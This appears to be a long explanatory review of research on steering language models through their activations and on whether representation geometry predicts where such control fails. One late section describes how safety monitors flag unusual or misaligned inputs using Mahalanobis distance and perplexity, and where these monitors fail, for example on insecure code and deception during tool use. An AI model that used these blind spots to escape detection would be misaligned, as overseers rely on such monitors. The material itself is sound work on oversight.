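Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons without altering their activity, so their results concern reading a variable, not controlling it. They also define a parallelism score, closer to what steering needs, which compares the directions in which a variable changes under different conditions. In the example, it is the cosine of the angle between the step from blunt to polite in cooking and the same step in law, so it is 1 when the steps are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* takes a very high score as a sign that a classifier will also work on pairs outside its training set.

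Neither measure guarantees that a steering vector will move a representation to the right place. The cooking questions are still at (0, 0) and (2, 0) in the table, so a classifier trained on them puts its cut-off halfway between them, where the first number is 1.

| Blunt law | Polite law | Law questions classified correctly | Parallelism score | Distance by which (2, 0) misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
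| (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (0.5, 5) | 1 of 2 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| (0, 3) | (1.5, 5) | 2 of 2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (−3, 3) | (−1, 3) | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 |

When polite law is at (1.5, 5), the classifier makes no mistakes but the vector misses by 2.1. A classifier only has to put each activation on the correct side of a boundary, and an activation can be on the correct side but far from where steering would take it. When polite law is at (4, 3), the direction is right but the vector would need a strength of 2. The last row is like the earlier shift in the legal letters, where the classifier failed but the vector still worked.

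### Why a network might depart from the pattern

A network that followed the pattern perfectly would make some distinctions impossible for a linear readout. With polite law at (2, 3), the four activations form a rectangle, and no linear readout can respond to polite cooking and blunt law while ignoring polite law and blunt cooking. The activations in each pair add up to (2, 3), so any weighted sum of the coordinates gives both pairs the same total and can't be high for both members of one pair and low for both members of the other.

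Bernardi and colleagues measure this kind of flexibility with shattering dimensionality, the average performance of a linear classifier over all the ways to split the conditions into two equal groups. The monkeys' task had eight conditions, which can be split in 35 ways. A perfectly regular arrangement scores low when there are many conditions, and a random one scores high. The monkeys' neurons scored high on both this measure and the cross-condition test. Simulations showed that a moderately distorted rectangle can also score high on both.

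The distortion harms a steering vector but not a classifier. Suppose each activation in the example has a third number, which is 1 for polite law and 0 for the other three, giving (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1). A linear readout can split these into any two groups, and the cooking classifier still identifies politeness correctly in law. But adding the steering vector (2, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0) gives (2, 3, 0), which lacks the part specific to polite law. Such a part may be most useful to a language model where a combination calls for its own response. For example, refusing a distressed user may take more than the usual refusal plus the usual sympathy.

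A curved representation can pass the cross-condition test. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives the example of a ring. A classifier that learns to separate top from bottom on the left half of the ring also works on the right half if the ring lies in a plane, but it works less well on the right half if the ring bends out of its plane. A developer with a curved representation therefore needs to know how it bends beyond the part she has recorded.

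### A model's estimates of a mean and a spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* examines curved representations in a language model, using a task with an exactly known answer. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a chosen mean and standard deviation. Each number is a single token, so they could compare the model's next-token probabilities with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely.

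The researchers then averaged the activations for each distribution. The averages followed one smooth curve as the mean rose from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another as the standard deviation rose from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Models from the OLMo and LFM families showed similar shapes.

The researchers tested steering by trying to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Adding half of the vector from 300 to 700 moved the mean but made the distribution much too wide. Moving the activation along a spline through the average activations instead kept the standard deviation close to 100.

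The failure of the straight route is more surprising than it looks, because the researchers steered at the last layer. If the model's predictions were perfectly normal, its score for a number *x* would be

score = −(*x* − mean)² / (2 × standard deviation²) + constant

Averaging these scores for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the scores for a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores are a linear function of the last layer's activation, so the straight route would have worked in this ideal case. The excess width must come from ways the real model departs from the ideal, such as how it scores very unlikely numbers. A developer who knew only what the model was computing could not have predicted the excess width.

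The model can also produce a wide distribution naturally. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted distribution widened and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. After several switches in the same prompt, the model moved between the two estimates faster and by a more direct path. The path therefore depended on the earlier numbers in the prompt, so a path recorded in one prompt may not match the one the model takes in another.

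### Values between and beyond the recorded ones

The researchers had recorded averages at intervals of 50, including one at 500, so the steering experiment tested whether a curve leads accurately to a value they already had. Their probes are more relevant to values they lacked. They trained a classifier with a separate direction for each mean and found that neighbouring means had similar directions. They also estimated the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400, and reported that the estimate resembled the direction trained on examples of 350.

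Probes failed on values far from those used to train them. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs of higher means, and its accuracy fell further with distance from the training values. The paper attributes this to curvature, meaning that no single direction represents "a higher mean" throughout the range. This test alone is weak evidence of curvature, because even if the means lay along a straight line, a probe with its cut-off between 300 and 350 would put 600 and 650 on the same side unless the cut-off was moved. The steering results are better evidence.

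The researchers also steered with the probes' directions, changing direction gradually as the mean rose. This held the standard deviation steady for means between 300 and about 500, but not reliably over the rest of the range.

### Combining a change in the mean with a change in the spread

The paper's test of new combinations closely follows the argument about polite law questions. The researchers had one curve for the mean and one for the standard deviation, which crossed at an anchor where the mean was 500 and the standard deviation 100. They predicted the activation for any other combination by adding the two changes:

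predicted activation = anchor + (change along the mean curve) + (change along the spread curve)

To predict the activation for a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 20, for instance, they would add the step from 500 to 700, recorded at a standard deviation of 100, to the step from 100 to 20, recorded at a mean of 500. The predictions did not match the averages recorded for those combinations, as they would have if the two concepts acted independently, and the paper suggests that the mean and the standard deviation interact.

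The score formula shows why some interaction between the mean and the standard deviation is unavoidable near the end of the model. Raising the mean by 100 adds 100*x* / (standard deviation²) to the score for each number *x*, plus a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. This is 0.01 for each unit of *x* at a standard deviation of 100, and 0.25, or 25 times as much, at 20. A step recorded at one standard deviation therefore has the right direction at another but the wrong length.

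Wurgaft and colleagues argue that distances between activations reflect distances between outputs. The argument from parallel steps requires a change in one concept to have the same length whatever the other concepts are. These can't both be true in this task, because the same change in the mean affects a narrow distribution much more than a wide one. A developer might still correct for this if she knew how the length varied. A formula gives that variation in this task, but nobody has such a formula for politeness.

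An independent reproduction in May 2026 confirmed most of the findings, including the curves, the spline's advantage, the probes' failure on distant values and the failure of the additive prediction. The additive prediction was accurate near the anchor and least accurate for combinations whose mean and spread were both far from the anchor's.

In the reproduction, the estimated probe directions matched the trained ones substantially less closely than the paper had reported, even under many variants of the procedure and with the original code. The reported match had been the paper's most direct evidence that a developer could fill in a value she had not recorded. The reproduction also found that a reported drop in the number of dimensions at the last layer disappeared when the probes were trained with a different algorithm. Both studies used the same model and the same numerical task, so the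 results may not extend to ordinary language.

### Maps that a model forms from its prompt

The calendar with eight invented days is a harder case because it exists only in a user's prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues came closest to this kind of novelty when they assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a sequence of 2,048 words that followed a random walk over the grid. Each step went to a neighbouring square, but never straight back to the previous one.

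The prompt did not mention a grid, and the words' ordinary meanings did not help predict the next word, so the model had to work out which words could follow which. A second experiment placed 81 words on a cylinder, a nine-by-nine grid with two opposite edges joined. By the end of the prompt, the model gave over 80% of its probability to words that were neighbours on the cylinder.

The activations formed a map of the grid. The researchers averaged the activations for each square and fitted a surface through the averages, with a two-dimensional version of the spline they had used for weekdays. The surface curved like part of a sphere, which they attribute to the walk visiting central squares more often than those at the edge. For both the grid and the cylinder, distances along the activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along a similar surface fitted to the outputs. Straight-line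 distances correlated at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

Steering along the surface moved the model's predictions through the squares in order. When the researchers changed only the vertical position, the horizontal position stayed almost the same, and vice versa, which they call factored control. Linear steering made the predictions jump from the starting square to the destination.

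Part of this success comes from how the researchers built the surface. They gave the fitting procedure each word's true position on the grid, and the surface passes exactly through every average. A path down a column therefore goes through the recorded average for each square in it, which is close to what the model computes when it reaches that square by itself. As with the weekdays, the points between squares are the more informative test.

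The researchers also fitted a new surface for each structure instead of reusing one from another grid. These experiments therefore show that the procedure for making a map carries over, but not that a learned map does. To use this procedure on a new prompt, a developer would need to know the structure the prompt describes and have activations for every part of it. A stricter test would leave one square out when fitting the surface and check whether the surface predicted that square's activation, or assign new words to the same grid and reuse the old surface.

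Wurgaft and colleagues point out that regularities in the training data may explain the ring of months, but can't directly explain a map of words whose positions they had just invented. They suggest that the activation geometry constrains the model's output even in new situations, and the experiments provide some evidence for this. If so, a developer could still hope to learn something about an unfamiliar input by measuring the activations it produces, even though older measurements would not give her the map.

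### The same image from two different networks

All of these methods depend on the network's representations having an orderly arrangement. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training may not produce one, even in a network whose outputs are perfect, and proposes that trained networks tend to have fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured when separate mechanisms handle the same concept in different contexts, and entangled when concepts that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage behind it.

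Either fault would undermine the prediction about polite law questions. If the network handled politeness in law separately from politeness in cooking, a vector made from cooking questions might have no effect on law questions. If politeness and topic were entangled, the vector might also change the topic.

Their main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single image. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Researchers can plot any neuron's activity across the image in the same way to see how the picture forms layer by layer.

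One of the networks, which produces an image of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 images and the site mutated and combined them to make the next generation. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in a network of the same design and trained it to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. The resulting image looks identical to the original.

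The networks differ a great deal internally. The evolved network shows left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the final layer.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink, while the rest of the face stayed mostly intact. In the trained network, changing a single weight warped the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. The paper shows examples chosen to present both networks at their best, and the researchers have published the full set.

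Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights at once in random directions, because the trained network might be just as orderly along combinations of neurons, which tests of single weights and neurons would not reveal. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations, but the trained one did not. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, and the trained network remained disordered when they replaced its unusual activation functions with a standard one.

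### What exhaustive testing cannot reveal

The skull experiment is a strong counterexample to the idea that good behaviour implies good internal order. Its only inputs are pixel coordinates, so looking at the whole image tests the network on every input. The two networks still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent for every observed output and yet disagree under intervention. A developer therefore can't infer from tests of unsteered behaviour alone how the model will respond to steering.

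The experiment is weaker evidence about novel inputs because it didn't test any. Kumar and colleagues expect disorder to harm generalisation where training examples are sparse, but both networks had already drawn every pixel correctly. The experiment also involved changing weights, whereas steering changes activations.

The comparison also favours the evolved network in one respect. Picbreeder mutated its networks in every generation and people chose among the results, so a lineage whose images fell apart after small changes would have offered them little worth choosing. The trained network only had to match one fixed image, so it faced no pressure to withstand such changes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the search process matters. In earlier research, networks evolved towards a fixed target image also became more bloated than the Picbreeder originals, which suggests that having a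 single target may matter more than gradient descent.

A language model learns from a vast range of text, not from one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might eventually learn that skulls are symmetric, but they leave that experiment to future research.

### Uneven skills in larger models

Most evidence of fracture in language models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 how many things someone had if they had three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. They infer that the model used different procedures for adding stationery and adding birds.

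GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned one general procedure for adding, or enough separate procedures to cover both cases, but its answers alone don't show which.

In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed all three times when asked to do the same with the words of a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Each comparison rests on a few attempts, and other explanations are possible. For example, replacing words at random makes a sentence ungrammatical, and training on fluent text may make a model less likely to write one, even if it counts positions the same way for words and numbers. OpenAI has since released much more capable models.

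Studies of models' internals provide more direct support for the idea of fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of OthelloGPT, which found that the network tracked the board with many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied. They also cite research on how Claude adds 36 and 59, in which one part of the computation relied on a rough estimate of the total. These findings fit the idea, but they don't show how common fracture is or whether it affects traits such as politeness and honesty.

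### Networks that keep independent variables apart

Ordinary training sometimes produces orderly representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tested small transformers on artificial sequences with several hidden variables. A network could represent every combination of the variables separately, which would take 242 dimensions, or give each variable its own set of dimensions, which would take only 10. Five variables with three possible values each would give these totals. Specifying a probability for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. Specifying probabilities for each variable separately takes two numbers per variable, or 10 in total.

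The paper concludes that transformers learn the second, factored form. Steering needs this form because changing one variable then does not affect the dimensions of the others. The networks in the paper's main figures have 120-dimensional activations, too small for the 242-dimensional form, so lack of space could have forced the result. The paper therefore also tests networks with enough room for either form.

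The transformers may differ from the skull network because of their training data. The skull network was trained on a single image, which can't show the mouth changing width while the eyes stay fixed, so training did not push the network to represent them separately. The transformers learned from sequences whose underlying variables could change separately. If this explains the difference, a steering vector should carry over best between concepts that were freely combined in the training data, and least well to combinations that were rare there. Developers are also least likely to have tested those rare combinations.

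## Can measurements of geometry predict where control will fail?

A developer can't test every rare combination, but measurements of geometry might help her predict where control will fail, even if she controls the model by other means, such as a prompt. She would have to be able to use them to identify, before anything went wrong, a behaviour, a model or a single input that was likely to be hard to control.

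### Agreement among the examples behind a vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues looked at the examples used to make a steering vector for signs that it would be unreliable. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, one set per behaviour. For each behaviour, they made vectors from 250 questions and tested them on 500 others.

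They first tested whether the choice of prompt made steering unreliable. They used seven types of prompt, each containing one or more of three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors made from the same questions with different types of prompt often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well. Each type moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions the wrong way. That share varied much more between behaviours, from 3% for some to 50% for others.

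Two measurements of the examples' activations helped explain this range. One is directional agreement, the cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for a single question. In the four-sentence example, both polite sentences differ from their blunt versions by (3, 1), so agreement is 1. If half the pairs were refusals, which differ by (0, 3), the vector would be (1.5, 2) and agreement would fall to about 0.8. The differences mostly pointed the same way for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but were scattered for the hardest, with some at right angles to the vector.

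The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations:

*d*′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average positions along the steering vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. The blunt sentences scored 4 and 8 on the earlier probe, and the polite ones scored 14 and 18. The averages are therefore 6 and 16, both standard deviations are 2, and *d*′ is 5. If the scores had been 0 and 12 for the blunt sentences and 10 and 22 for the polite ones, the averages would be the same, but *d*′ would be 1.7 and the groups would overlap.

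Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher agreement and better separation, and it shifted answers in the wrong direction on fewer questions. A developer can calculate agreement and separation from the examples alone, before steering the model.

But she can't tell from a low score whether she needs a different method or better examples. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour, but the earlier paper also allows that a direction may exist that the examples brought out poorly.

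The same relationship appears in other models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compared several measures of separation on six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets. A signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58% of the variation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) instead measured how densely other features surround each sparse autoencoder feature. The rank correlation between this density and the steering strength a feature needed was −0.29 in a model with 2 billion parameters and −0.55 in one with 9 billion. Density could be used to rank features by difficulty, but not to predict the strength itself. In the larger model, the correlation weakened to −0.33 at a late layer, where 46% of features did not respond at any tested strength.

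All of these studies predict steering in the same kind of setting where the measurements were taken. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* cites another predictor, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models, and notes that it comes with no claim about what happens when the context changes. The predictions may still hold in new contexts, because Tan and colleagues found that traits kept roughly the same order of steerability when the prompts changed. A trait with scattered differences will therefore probably still be among the hardest to steer. That would help a developer decide which behaviours not to steer, but it wouldn't identify the inputs on which steering might fail.

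### A stability score for comparing models

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes two scores for judging which models can be steered and whether a model's representations have changed. Raju tested steering on sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one list of numbers and do not generate text.

Both scores start from a table of the distances between every pair of sentences, where distance is 1 minus the cosine. They differ in what they compare the table with:

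- The **unsupervised score** needs no labels. It splits the numbers in each embedding into two random halves, makes a distance table from each half, and calculates the rank correlation between the tables. It then averages the result over 30 splits. A high score means that both halves place the same sentences close together.
- The **supervised score** is the rank correlation between the model's distance table and an ideal one, in which sentences with the same label are at distance 0 and all others are equally far apart.

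In the four-sentence example, sentences with the same tone are 0 or 0.003 apart, and sentences with different tones are 0.030 or 0.051 apart. This order is perfect, but the supervised score is 0.85 rather than 1 because the ideal distance table has only two distinct values and the measured one has four.

To measure steerability, Raju trained a linear probe to predict the label from the embeddings, moved the embeddings along the probe's direction, and recorded the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. He calculated the scores on separate sentences. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of artificial sentences and of film reviews (SST-2), and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI).

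| | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 69 | 35 | 35 |
| Supervised score, correlation with steerability | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The same, after controlling for class separation | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Fisher discriminant, correlation with steerability | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Unsupervised score, correlation with steerability | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Effect of the probe's direction compared with random ones | 10.8 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

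The unsupervised score did well only on the artificial sentences, where sentiment was one of the main things that varied. Film reviews vary in many other ways, so a model can arrange them consistently without arranging them by sentiment. A developer therefore has to test whether a model is steerable for a specific behaviour, using labelled examples of it, rather than whether it is steerable in general.

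The supervised correlations are strong, but the Fisher discriminant, a much older measure of how far apart two classes are relative to their spread, did almost as well. The supervised score still seems to add some information, since its correlation stayed above 0.6 after Raju controlled for the Fisher discriminant and another measure of separation.

The larger problem is that steering is measured as a drop in a probe's accuracy. A drop shows that the embeddings moved across the probe's boundary, not that any text changed. Its size also depends on the starting accuracy. With two equally common classes, a large enough push puts every sentence on the same side of the boundary and leaves the probe at about 50%, so a probe that starts at 95% can lose 45 points, while one that starts at 70% can lose only 20. Models with well-separated classes would therefore score as more steerable even if they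 were no easier to control. The partial correlations control for separation, which removes some of this effect, but they do not control for starting accuracy.

On MNLI, the task with the highest correlation, the probe's direction was only 1.3 times as effective as a random one. Much of the score's predictive power there may come from how easily a push in any direction disturbs the probe. Raju lists extending the work to models that generate text as future work.

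### Detecting changes in a model

The unsupervised score was more useful for detecting drift, meaning a change in a model's representations after further training or damage. Drift matters to a developer who fitted a control on one version of a model and wants to know whether it still applies to the next.

Across 23 pairs of language models before and after instruction tuning, the score showed an average change of 25%, compared with 13% for CKA, a standard measure of similarity between representations. The larger change doesn't necessarily mean the score is more accurate. When Raju added increasing amounts of noise to 26 embedding models, the score, CKA and a third measure, Procrustes distance, tracked the loss of accuracy almost equally well, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94.

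The measures differed more in when they gave a warning. With the alarm set at a change of 5%, the new score went off before CKA in 19 of the 26 models and at the same time in the other seven. Procrustes distance went off earliest, but it raised false alarms in 44% of cases where accuracy had barely changed, compared with 7.3% for both the new score and CKA. (A figure caption gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for the new score.) A shared threshold favours whichever measure gives larger readings. In a comparison without a threshold, the three were nearly tied, at 0.990, 0.988 and 0.987 out of 1.

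These tests compare two versions of a model on the same inputs, so they cannot predict whether control will fail when an unchanged model receives an unfamiliar input.

### Dimension and curvature

Research on vision has tested more directly whether geometry on familiar inputs predicts performance on new ones. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, used recordings from the visual cortex of mice looking at striped patterns. The researchers trained a linear decoder on a limited range of angles to read the stripes' orientation from neural activity, then tested it outside that range. The decoder worked on some of the new angles, and its performance correlated with the dimensionality and curvature of the manifold of neural responses.

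*Towards Understanding Robust Neural Coding Through Representational Geometry* (Ye, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the mouse experiment, reports that decoders generalised better when the manifold was straighter and had fewer dimensions. This fits the earlier finding that a probe for the mean of a list of numbers got worse further from its training values. A decoder learns one direction, which stays right further along the curve if the curve bends slowly.

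PredNet, an artificial network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, developed a similar geometry. Ye suggests that learning by prediction may tend to produce it. Language models also learn by prediction, but their representations aren't always straight, as the rings and curves described earlier show.

Image classifiers show the opposite relationship with dimension. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) trained many networks to sort pictures into ten classes, varying the architecture and training settings. All of them reached 88% to 95% accuracy on new pictures from the same classes. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations for pictures from unfamiliar classes. Networks did worse on the unfamiliar classes if their activations for the familiar ones had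 fewer effective dimensions.

The measure comes from a formula for how many dimensions a network needs to keep its classes apart:

*N* = *P* · *D* / (Ψ · (1 + 1/*R*²))

*P* is the number of classes. *D* is the effective dimension of the cloud of activations for one class, and *R* is the cloud's radius relative to its distance from the centre. Ψ ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the network compresses its classes more than it needs to. With ten classes, *R* = 1 and Ψ = 1, reducing *D* from 10 to 5 cuts *N* from 50 to 25. The lower-dimensional clouds make the familiar classes easier to tell apart, but they may also lack the variation needed to distinguish unfamiliar ones. Chou and colleagues interpret low values of *D* and Ψ as a sign that the network relies on a narrow set of features, such as grass when recognising cows.

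They tested this on publicly available networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set was always more accurate on the original task. Choosing the set with higher *D* and Ψ correctly predicted which would do better on new classes in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the more accurate set was right only 37% of the time.

The rule did much better on convolutional networks than on vision transformers. It was right in 80 of 99 comparisons on the 11 convolutional networks, but in only 12 of 27 on the three vision transformers, which is slightly worse than chance. Three networks are too few to show that the rule fails on transformers in general, but most language models are transformers, and Chou and colleagues leave language to future work.

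The rule also applies to only one kind of novelty. When the new pictures showed familiar classes with added noise or altered brightness, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. An earlier paper using the same measures, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), found that the signs of failure also differed between architectures. In some networks the clouds for new classes grew wider, while in ResNet-18 they gained dimensions.

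The results from mice and image classifiers don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different tasks. The mouse decoder had to extend one continuous variable to new values without retraining, which is easier when the representation is a simple, nearly straight curve. More varied activations help with the image networks' task, which was to supply information for distinctions they had never made. Nobody has tested either rule on steering, but a developer extending a formality control to higher levels might look for low-dimensional representations, and one who expects entirely new kinds of request might look for high-dimensional ones.

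### Distance from familiar activations

A developer who has chosen her model and control still needs the warning about individual inputs. The obvious approach is to measure how far an input's activation is from those she has tested. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, so researchers often use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much familiar activations vary in each direction:

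distance² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

Here *h* is the new activation, μ is the average of the familiar ones, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose familiar activations have a standard deviation of 3 in their first number and 0.5 in their second, and the two vary independently. A new activation that differs from the average by 3 in only the first number has a distance of 1, which is quite ordinary, while the same difference in only the second number gives a distance of 6.

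*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, calculates one average for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones. It flags a new prompt as unfamiliar if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer average exceeds a threshold. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simplified version of this distance to the change in the activation from each layer to the next. This version ignores how the numbers in an activation vary together, so for an activation of 4,096 numbers it needs 4,096 standard deviations instead of a matrix with over 8 million distinct entries. The paper reports that inputs that trigger misbehaviour stand out most in directions where ordinary processing hardly varies, which are the directions the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

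*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested whether such distances help monitors catch kinds of misaligned behaviour that were absent from their training data. The researchers started with guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and added the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. With both additions, the monitors caught more misaligned examples on all but one dataset, and the average share caught rose by 7 percentage points.

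The gain was largest where the activations were visibly unusual. On some datasets, including insecure code and deception when using software tools, every method caught less than 20% of the misaligned examples. A monitor that has processed plenty of code is unlikely to flag insecure code as unusual, because it resembles other code.

False alarms also make warnings less useful. Suppose a control fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and an alarm catches 90 of these failures but also goes off on 5% of the other inputs. It will give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its warnings will be correct. A developer who paid people to check every flagged input would spend most of that money on replies that were fine.

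### Familiar-looking inputs that defeat the control

Distance measurements can miss novel texts partly because many detectors first average the activations over all the tokens in a text, which can discard the evidence of novelty. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that a familiar text and a novel one can have the same average. If one text has two tokens at (0, 4) and (4, 0) and another has both tokens at (2, 2), their averages are identical, so any distance between those averages is zero. The paper proposes a detector that learns how to weight the tokens instead.

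The network may also have discarded the evidence that an input is new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors relying on a trained classifier's features test whether an input's features are far from familiar ones, which isn't the same as whether the input is new. A classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs, for instance, might represent a fox by the features it shares with dogs, and the fox would then look familiar. The researchers also argue that larger models and more data do not remove such errors.

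Even a perfect novelty detector would miss many failures of control. In the experiments by Braun and colleagues, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the questions, even though these came from the same datasets as the questions used to make the vectors and were not novel. The distance describes where the activation starts, but the result of steering also depends on how later layers process the change.

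A more direct way to predict failure would be to measure how the model responds to the control. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) does this with 1.4 million steered replies, covering 150 concepts and labelled by whether steering succeeded. For the first few tokens of a reply, the researchers compared the activations at each layer with and without steering. They then trained a classifier on these comparisons to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. The classifier can make this prediction before the model writes the rest of the reply, and the researchers used it to find a suitable steering strength with a small fraction of the usual computation.

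This kind of predictor takes its measurements from the new input itself, which is what the developer needs. But it learns to recognise success from labelled replies, so it could be wrong in a setting where the same early signs lead to a different outcome. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* planned to include such a predictor in its comparison of chat and agent tasks, but could not score it because it requires success labels for individual examples, which the experiments had not produced.
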